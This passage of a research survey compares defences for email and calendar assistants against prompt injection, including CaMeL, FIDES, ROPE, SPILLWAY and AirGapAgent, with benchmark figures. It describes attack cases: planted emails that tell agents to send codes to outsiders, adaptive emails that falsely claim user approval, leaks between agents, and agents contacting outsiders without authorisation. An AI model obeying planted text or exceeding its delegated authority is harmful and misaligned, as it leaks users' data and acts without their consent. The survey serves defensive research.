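1. The quarantined model reads the email thread but has no access to the calendar. It returns the other person's proposed times, each chosen from a fixed list of time slots, and stores a description of the meeting in a variable.
2. The privileged model sees those times and the user's calendar, but not the emails. It either accepts a time or proposes others.
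3. If it proposes others, a third model writes the reply from the user's original request and the list of times.
4. If it accepts, software adds the event to the calendar and fills in the description from the variable.

The researchers simulated 100 negotiations using GPT-4o. They put a code word in the description of every calendar event and had a malicious correspondent ask for the whole calendar. An undefended assistant leaked the code word in 63 negotiations, and the protected assistant never did. With honest correspondents, the protected assistant arranged 91 percent of meetings and the undefended one arranged 90 percent.

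A correspondent can still learn when the user is free, because the assistant has to propose times. The event description also puts an outsider's words into the calendar, so the assistant must treat them as untrusted when it next reads the event.

The method works well for scheduling because times fit into a list. When Jacob and colleagues applied it to fixing software bugs, the privileged model received only a file number and line numbers instead of the bug report. The attack success rate fell from 94.3 percent to zero, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 49.7 to 14.6 percent. They also say that finding a suitable set of types for a job can be hard.

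### "Reply to this email with the information it asks for"

For the reply request, suppose a supplier asks when a delivery is due, and the answer is in an email from Ben, a colleague. Suppose also that the company treats email from colleagues as trusted.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | The user and the supplier |
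| Ben's email | Trusted | The user and Ben |
| The draft reply, made from both emails | Untrusted | The user |

The draft fails the permitted-flow policy because the supplier may not read Ben's email. Whether sending it counts as a trusted action depends on which inputs must be trusted. The user chose to reply and pointed to the message, so the decision and the recipient are trusted, provided the mail system has verified the sender's address. If the policy checks only those two, the software sends the draft whatever it contains, so a sender who also asked about an unannounced merger might get an answer. If the policy requires the text to be trusted too, the software blocks every legitimate reply of this kind.

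*Flowsh* (2026) describes the principle behind accepting either policy. Data may go to someone not on its list of readers, but only if no attacker influenced its release. The reply request can't meet this condition, because the sender's question determines what the assistant looks up.

Someone therefore has to decide whether this supplier may have this delivery date. The software could show the user the draft next to Ben's email and ask. An organisation could also write a rule in advance, for example that suppliers may receive the delivery dates of their own orders. The assistant could enforce this rule by looking up the supplier's orders in company records and letting nothing from the mailbox into the reply except a date.

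Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask the user to release a piece of private data for general use. They kept approval for individual calls instead, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. For example, the supplier may need the delivery date today, but that doesn't make it appropriate to include the date in every later email.

### AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about these systems comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, 40 of them in the workspace, which contains an inbox, a calendar and a file store. It pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting, giving 629 test cases. For example, the user might ask how many appointments there are today, while an attacker has planted a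 message meant to make the agent send a security code to an outsider. A later version adds more attacker goals in the workspace, bringing the total to 949 cases.

Ordinary code checks the agent's answer and any changes to the simulated accounts. The designers did not use a language model as the judge because an attack that worked on the agent might also work on the judge. They report utility with and without an attack, and the share of cases in which the attacker achieves their goal.

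AgentDojo's fixed attacks are now easy for some models to resist. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted the suite for groups of cooperating agents. Without an added defence, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5 percent. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless the same model is vulnerable without it. With GPT-4.1, for example, the rate fell from 36.1 percent without CaMeL to 0.5 percent when each agent ran it.

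### What the protection costs

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, ran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 legitimate tasks when there was no attack. Progent completed 59 and let 24 attacks through.

Much of this loss seems to come from CaMeL's policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with and without the policies on the 21 Slack tasks, using newer models.

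| Model | Tasks completed without policies | With policies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) similarly found that switching on the policies halved CaMeL's utility on the banking tasks. Without policies, CaMeL still prevents outside text from adding actions to the program, but it no longer protects against a planted recipient. Better models may fail fewer tasks when planning in code, but they can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

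CaMeL also needs more computing power than an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. AgentDojo recorded three successes with the policies on, which the team judged to be scoring errors or harmless. FIDES's calls to the quarantined model add delay and use more tokens. The team had not optimised this overhead and gives no figures for it.

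### Labels that spread until everything is blocked

If the planning model reads one untrusted email, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured the effect by adding label checks to an ordinary agent, without hiding anything in variables. The table gives the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
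| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks halved the ordinary agent's score on workspace tasks. FIDES recovered more than half of that loss by hiding untrusted text in variables. It did worse on travel tasks because the policies rarely blocked anything there and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of them.

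Kolluri and colleagues argue that these comparisons are unfair to label checks, because a real product without them would ask the user to confirm each consequential action instead of letting the agent act freely. They therefore counted the tasks each agent could complete without asking the user anything. Their system, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid plans the software would block.

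| Agent, using o3-mini | AgentDojo tasks completed without asking |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Asks only when a label check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

The agent that always asks needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 18.8 for FIDES. People pay less attention after many prompts, so fewer prompts may also lead to better decisions about the ones that remain.

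PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for a message rather than approve each action that follows from it. If a harmless email contains ten chores, the user can vouch for it once instead of giving the ten approvals required if the agent simply opened it. But if the user misses a planted instruction in that email, the software will no longer block it. The researchers assumed that users would catch every attack, but the studies of human reviewers make that hard to believe.

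### Checking where a value came from

Two newer systems recover some of the lost utility by letting the planning model read outside text and by checking only the most dangerous inputs to each tool call, such as the recipient of an email or payment. Neither system sets the order of the agent's actions in advance.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a model read the user's request before the task starts and decide where each sensitive value may come from. Possible sources are the request itself, a sender the user named, and protected records such as past transactions. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, the agent may use an account number from that email only if the mail system has verified that Alice sent it. Ordinary code then checks that each sensitive value appears in a permitted source, so rewording the attack makes no difference. However, ROPE would presumably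 accept an account number that Alice had copied from an attacker's message.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, the benchmark on which CaMeL had earlier completed no tasks. With GPT-4o mini, ROPE completed 36.7 percent of tasks and let 0.3 percent of attacks succeed. An undefended agent completed 46.7 percent of tasks, but 49.6 percent of attacks on it succeeded. DRIFT completed 18.3 percent of tasks and Progent 6.7 percent.

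*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) works without a plan or policy for each task. It relies on email tools returning a sender's address in a separate field from the message text. The agent may write to an address that the user named, or to one that came from such a field and isn't repeated in free text, such as the body of a message. If the user asks the agent to send a report to an address in meeting notes, the software initially refuses, but a separate model may then allow the email if the user's request supports both the recipient and the content. SPILLWAY also removes text that looks like planted instructions, and the separate model can't approve an address found in the removed text.

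AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against SPILLWAY in tests with three models. The system added less than one model call and half a second per task, while MELON, Progent and DRIFT added between 2.2 and 13.6 calls. Lim and colleagues also ran their own comparison of SPILLWAY and ROPE, using one small model. They report that SPILLWAY completed more tasks on all seven sets, and that some attacks got past ROPE on three of them.

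SPILLWAY normally allows the answer to the reply request because the sender's address comes from the right field. It doesn't check whether the sender is allowed to have the information. Lim and colleagues state that their guarantee covers an action's destination but not its contents. If an attacker writes from their own address, that address would also be in a permitted field, a case the team treats as a separate stress test.

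### Who writes the labels and policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that requiring this of ordinary users makes him deeply nervous. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

A few general policies may cover many tasks. Costa and colleagues covered all of AgentDojo with three, all based on the trusted-action and permitted-flow policies. They also needed correct labels, which were easier to assign in the benchmark because they could mark as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. Nobody has a list of the fields that attacks will use in a real mailbox. The team inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but a real email may have been shared more widely.

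Labels can also be too coarse. FIDES failed one workspace task because all email text was labelled untrusted, so it couldn't tell a genuine password-reset link from a fake one. Verified sender addresses might solve this. A developer could also relabel a message as trusted once a detector finds nothing wrong with it, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector being right.

### Where the tracking stops

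The guarantees apply only while the labels stay with the data. A developer might divide an assistant into separate mail, calendar and file agents, with a coordinator that assigns them tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a similar system in which every agent ran CaMeL without data policies, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction, which the planning models of the database agent and the coordinator never received. But the coordinator's program put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages, and that agent treated the whole request as if its user had written it. It sent the summary to Julie and emailed it to an outsider.

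The same thing happened to Progent when it treated a model-written summary as the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the problem by sending instructions and data separately between agents and keeping the labels on the data. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9 percent with no defence, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL alone, and zero with the fix.

Garby and colleagues found a subtler gap inside CaMeL. CaMeL marks a value as secret when a program changes it because of something secret, but not when the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason, even though the lack of a change can reveal just as much. They wrote a short program that uses this gap to reveal whether an account balance is above a certain amount. An outsider's email can't add such code to CaMeL's plan, but the example shows that the label checks don't cover every leak. Garby and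 colleagues' own system has a machine-checked proof covering this kind of flow, and only two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded against it.

### Text that misleads without breaking a rule

An attacker can also do harm by changing what people believe. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but included the recommendation when it quoted the reviews to the user. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack. The paper attributes this result to a flaw in the scoring, since the policy allows public reviews to reach the user. But the recommendation can still influence the user's next booking.

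The same problem affects summaries. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, which FIDES would send to the right person. Requiring the summary's text to be trusted would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer summarise any outside mail. Restricted data types, like other strict formats, can also carry false values.

Labels don't catch the model's own mistakes either. If the assistant misreads a trusted email and tells the boss the wrong meeting time, every label is correct and the message goes out. Kolluri and colleagues therefore say that label checks can replace a user's approval only as a defence against attacks. The user still has to read the draft to catch an error like the wrong meeting time.

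## Why the design depends on the assistant's job

Label checks, fixed plans and task policies all need someone to decide in advance what the assistant may do, which is much easier when the assistant has one job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore advise developers to build agents for specific applications. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection as long as both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models.

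### The argument and its premises

A general-purpose agent has powerful tools, reads text from outsiders and accepts any task. The argument for designing around a specific job depends on four assumptions: better training and detection will make attacks on a general-purpose agent rarer but never rule them out; limits enforced by ordinary software can rule some attacks out; a developer can set tight limits only after deciding what the agent is for; and an agent with those limits is still useful.

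The assumption about training has held up so far, although models have improved greatly since the paper came out in 2025. Gray Swan's fixed attacks rarely work on Claude Fable 5.1, but its trained attacker succeeded in every test scenario against Opus 5, even with Anthropic's probes in place.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found a similar gap with an email assistant. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should not have sent any mail. A fixed set of test emails got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send mail in 0.67 percent of cases. When another model revised the emails over repeated attempts, the rate rose to 96.7 percent, mostly through false claims that the user had already approved the action. The best of these emails also worked 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4. The attacking model had the assistant's system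 prompt, which a real attacker might not have. Newer assistants may also do better.

These attacks worked only because the assistant still had its sending tool. If the assistant had made its plan before reading any mail, the plan would not have included a call to that tool, and all the attacks would have failed.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian nevertheless criticise designs that isolate the assistant from outside text. Suppose an employee emails to ask for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An assistant that cannot act on outside text will withhold the refund even if the claim is true. If a genuine approval and a false one look identical to the assistant, it must pay with the same probability p in both cases. It then falls for the attack with probability p and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p, so reducing either error increases the other by the same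 amount.

The assistant can avoid this trade-off only by checking the claim, for example in the company's records or with the user. How often it receives claims it can't check depends on its job. An assistant that handles only refunds might need access to just one set of approval records, whereas a general-purpose assistant will receive all kinds of claims.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that limits are easier to write for narrow agents. The paper reviews 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety for rules that someone could verify from an agent's actions. Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents had such rules for the agent as a whole, for example that an airline agent must not cancel a flight that has already been flown. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did. The review covers only rules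 that researchers have already written, so it doesn't show that such rules are impossible for general-purpose agents.

The team then examined 126 requirements, many written by a language model, for three narrow agents. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of them, and all but five of those needed only simple checks. By comparison, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 on a customer-service benchmark still left 20 percent of runs breaking a requirement, down from 52 percent.

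An executive assistant falls between a narrow agent and a general-purpose one. It has few tools, so a developer can write firm rules about recipients and deletions. But its user's mail may be about anything, so no list of rules can cover what every correspondent is allowed to know.

### The email and calendar assistant

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues begin each case study by asking who might attack. For an email assistant, they trust the user, who already has all of the assistant's access, but not the outsiders who can send it email. They compare three main designs.

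| Design | Cost to the user | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
| The user confirms each consequential action | Low on a desktop, higher by voice | Hiding data in a draft that looks harmless |
| The assistant fixes its plan first | Low, if the plan can handle an unknown number of recipients | Changing the recipients or text of planned messages |
| A quarantined model reads outside text | Low, since outsiders should not be giving the assistant new instructions | Tampering with a draft, for example to mislead a colleague or the colleague's assistant |

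The costs in the table are the team's judgements. Later tests of systems such as FIDES and CaMeL found higher ones.

The designs work better together. A fixed plan prevents extra actions even if the user is inattentive, so the user only needs to check the recipients and text.

All three designs rely on the user's good faith. The user approves the actions, and the user's request determines the plan.

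### When the user may be the attacker

The paper's booking assistant makes appointments and reservations with service providers. Its user might ask for other customers' recorded allergies while booking a table, or try to find out a colleague's schedule. Asking the user to confirm such requests doesn't help, because the user is the attacker. A fixed plan doesn't help either if the user's request makes the plan harmful.

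The main defence is to give the assistant only the current user's access. This helps little in a personal mailbox, but in a booking system it prevents the user from reaching other people's data, however cleverly they word the request.

Outsiders can also attack the booking assistant. A hotel could put instructions in its description to make the assistant choose an expensive suite, and someone could hide instructions in a calendar event. The user's access rights don't stop these attacks, so the developer also needs a fixed plan and a quarantined model to read the descriptions. When the assistant only needs to find a free time, software can withhold the descriptions of calendar events.

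The furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot reads mostly the company's own information, so planted instructions are less likely, as long as that information excludes product reviews. If an employee did plant some, the company could probably find out who. Customers are the greater risk. They might try to return someone else's order, which the company can prevent by making them log in. They might also get the chatbot to say something embarrassing and publish a screenshot.

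The chatbot therefore needs limits on what it will discuss. A classifier could reject requests that have nothing to do with furniture, but a customer could get around it by combining a relevant question with an irrelevant one. A stricter version accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list, but it also refuses legitimate requests that nobody anticipated. The developer can also remove the customer's words before a model writes the answer. This would be a poor defence for an email assistant, because the user's words are the most trustworthy text it receives.

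An executive assistant can turn into a booking assistant if its owner lets colleagues message it directly to arrange meetings. The colleagues are then users too, but they should not have the owner's access to the mailbox.

### Five facts about the deployment

| Question | Answer that permits a looser design | Answer that calls for a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write what the assistant reads? | Employees whom the company can identify | Anyone who has the user's address |
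| What can the assistant do? | Save drafts and private events | Send, pay or permanently delete |
| Is a person present? | The user is waiting for the result | The assistant works overnight |
| How does the user review its work? | On a screen that shows the whole draft | By voice or on a smartwatch |
| What starts the work? | The user's request | An incoming message |

A favourable answer to one question can make up for an unfavourable answer to another. An assistant may be able to read mail from anyone if it only saves drafts that the user later reads on a large screen. The answers can also change during the day. A user who asks for a reply while driving can't easily check the recipients, so the assistant could save a draft for later instead of reading out a request for approval.

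### Work that starts without the user

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that monitors the inbox and starts work when an email or invitation arrives or at a scheduled time. The assistant also takes requests directly from the user.

Some assistants decide for themselves when to help. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls them proactive and writes their first decision, whether to step in, as w = W(o, H), where o is what the assistant currently observes and H is its interaction history. If the assistant steps in, it then chooses what to propose and how to explain it. When o includes a new email, the sender can influence both whether the assistant acts and what it does.

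An assistant that starts work from incoming mail also lacks the user request that many defences depend on. Progent generates its policy from that request, and a fixed plan is based on it too. The developer has to use a standing instruction instead, such as "when a client asks for a meeting, propose three times". This can work for a narrow job, but "deal with whatever arrives" is too vague to produce a useful plan. Scheduled tasks are easier because the user has written the request in advance, though there may be nobody available to confirm the actions.

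Attackers also get more attempts if every message starts a new run. Someone who sends ten emails gets ten attempts, and the user may be asleep during all of them. When the assistant waits for requests instead, a hostile email has no effect until a request leads the assistant to read it.

Software can hold consequential actions until the user returns. By then an action may no longer make sense, for example because the time it proposes has been filled, so approvals need an expiry time or a fresh check.

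### A scheduling assistant with one job

The blog post *Building an AI Scheduling Assistant That Can't Go Rogue...I Hope* describes a working assistant with many of these limits. Its author wanted an agent, called GREMLIN, that could answer emailed meeting requests but not send mail freely.

1. GREMLIN reads the email, checks the author's calendar and chooses some times.
2. It passes the recipient's name and address, the type of meeting and the proposed times to a separate program, which rejects any field it does not expect.
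3. The program shows the author the proposal in Slack, with buttons to approve or reject it.
4. If the author approves, the program puts the details into a fixed email template and sends it. It copies in the other people on the thread, so GREMLIN does not choose them.
5. Once everyone agrees on a time, GREMLIN asks the program to create the calendar event, which also needs approval.

The program allows six types of meeting, lasting between 15 minutes and two hours. GREMLIN can propose at most five meeting times, all within the next 14 days. The program sends no more than 20 emails a day, and unanswered approval requests expire after 72 hours.

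GREMLIN itself still reads outsiders' emails and decides what to propose, so a hostile message could fool it. The harm is limited because GREMLIN can take few actions. It cannot write an email that quotes the mailbox, but it might propose a meeting the author does not want or reveal when the author is free.

GREMLIN can also attach a note explaining its reasoning, which the author sees but the recipient does not. The note helps the author find mistakes, but an attacker who controls the model could use it to make a bad proposal look reasonable, so the author has to check the recipient and times without relying on the note.

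The author says GREMLIN handles 90 percent of the scheduling work. The author had Claude review the code for security problems but reports no tests with real attacks. The limits cover only actions that go through this program, so any other tool GREMLIN has needs its own limits.

### What each correspondent may know

An assistant that writes ordinary replies has to decide what each recipient should know, whereas one that fills in a scheduling template avoids most of these decisions because the template only has space for scheduling details.

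Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, treats privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is, and the conditions under which it is shared. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives the example of a postal address, which a company may need to arrange a delivery but not to answer a question about a product.

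*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats sharing as appropriate only if the situation calls for the information and the person asking has a legitimate role in it. For instance, an accountant may need the user's salary to prepare a tax return, but not to arrange lunch.

Assistants differ widely in how well they make these judgements. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that leakage rates differed by more than 80 percentage points among agents that completed similar shares of their tasks. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks involving email, documents and other applications. The agents leaked information in 32.5 to 94.4 percent of single runs, and repeating each task five times added 4 to 19 percentage points. An organisation choosing an assistant therefore can't judge how often it will leak information from how well it completes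 tasks.

### Giving the assistant only what the task needs

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, proposed deciding what an assistant may disclose before it talks to anyone.

1. One model reads the user's task and personal data, and selects the data that the task needs. It never sees the other party's questions.
2. A second model talks to the other party but receives only the selected data.
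3. If the other party needs something else, the system can ask the user.

The other party can still fool the second model, but cannot obtain data the model does not have. The researchers compared this design with an ordinary agent, using Google's Gemini Ultra. Their hostile questions used a false story to make a disclosure seem justified.

| Agent | Private data withheld, ordinary questions | Private data withheld, hostile questions | Appropriate data shared, ordinary questions |
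|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |

These figures are out of date, because the models are from 2023 and early 2024. A specific job helps because a vague request gives the model little basis for deciding what is relevant. In the same paper, when the selecting model knew only the general area of the task, the average share of private data withheld fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent, even with ordinary questions. For restaurant recommendations it fell from 93.1 to 53.8 percent, though for doctor's appointments it stayed at 100 percent.

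AirGapAgent either passes on an item in full or withholds it. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) adds a middle option. Its system has two parts, called firewalls, between a user's assistant and a company's agent.

- **For the user's data**, a model replaces details with more general information before the assistant sees them. A home address might become "the Paris area", and an exact age might become "adult".
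- **For incoming messages**, a model converts the text into a fixed set of fields, such as a price or a room type. Ordinary code checks every field and replaces names with labels such as `hotel_1`. The format has no field for a general message, so persuasive language does not reach the assistant.

The team tested this with 864 attacks on assistants arranging travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5, the success rate fell from 84.7 to 10.2 percent for attempts to extract private data, and from 60.4 to 3.4 percent for attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions. Task quality mostly stayed the same or improved, although Gemini 2.5 Pro completed somewhat less of its travel tasks. When GPT-5 planned travel, attackers obtained private data in 67.3 percent of cases against the team's adaptation of AirGapAgent and 5.5 percent against the firewalls. The all-or-nothing approach did worst with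 information that the task needed only in a less detailed form.

The system needs separate rules for each subject. It tells a travel agent about a user's allergies, for example, but not an estate agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that a general-purpose application such as a search assistant can't restrict language this way, because its job is to read ordinary text. An executive assistant could therefore use the firewalls to book a hotel but would need another method to summarise a colleague's email.

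About three-quarters of the remaining manipulation cases involved offers that fitted the format but served the seller's interests, mostly in insurance. A seller can also enter a false price. Removing the sales talk may even make a false offer harder to recognise, because it leaves the assistant fewer warning signs.

Some failures were not caused by the other party. In one, a user asked the assistant to tell a manager that the user would be unavailable, and the assistant included details of the user's holiday. A firewall against outsiders does not prevent this, because the manager was a legitimate recipient.

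### The case for one general assistant

People want one assistant for everything because their work rarely divides into separate applications. Rescheduling a business trip may involve email, a calendar, an airline and an expense claim. Several narrow agents could share the work, but they would have to pass requests and data to one another, and even agents that each ran CaMeL were vulnerable when they mixed requests and data.

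*Sapien* (2026) argues that a fixed policy cannot suit a versatile agent. Sending money may be right when the user has asked for refunds, but it is theft when the user has asked only for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy would have to allow both payments or block both. *Sapien* instead proposes a separate policy for each task, as in Progent, so that the assistant can stay general while each task has narrow limits.

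The model that writes these policies is a possible weak point. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects to relying on a model to predict policies and make security decisions because models behave unpredictably. Hong and colleagues make a similar objection, but accept that asking users to write precise rules for every request would be impractical.

Better models may also make narrow designs less necessary. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person could, though it says relying on such a model will not always be feasible or affordable. Companies already let human secretaries handle confidential mail without proof that they can't be deceived. By that standard, a general assistant doesn't need such proof either, but it does need good judgement and limits on the damage it can do.

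The comparison with a secretary is imperfect because a deception that works on one copy of a model may work on many others. Training a model to resist prompt injection doesn't necessarily improve its judgement either. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests with harmless emails, a model trained this way sent mail the user had not authorised in 85.1 percent of cases, compared with 49.8 percent for the model it was based on.

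General assistants do better when users state their limits. The same researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked for both a permitted internal task and contact with an outsider, which the user had not approved. The table shows how often three models contacted the outsider.

| Model | No stated limit | User says outside messages need approval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
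| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

In a separate test, two models that had first handled some of the user's legitimate requests also carried out fewer requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. The share carried out fell from 29.9 to 7.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36.2 to 24.5 percent for GPT-5.4.

Neither test included an attacker, who might try to influence that history. An assistant can also lose a stated limit when its software compacts a long conversation. For actions that the user can't undo, software should therefore enforce the limit as well. A single assistant could still search all of a user's mail and draft replies on any subject. It could send meeting proposals through a program as restrictive as GREMLIN's and leave every other message for the user to send.
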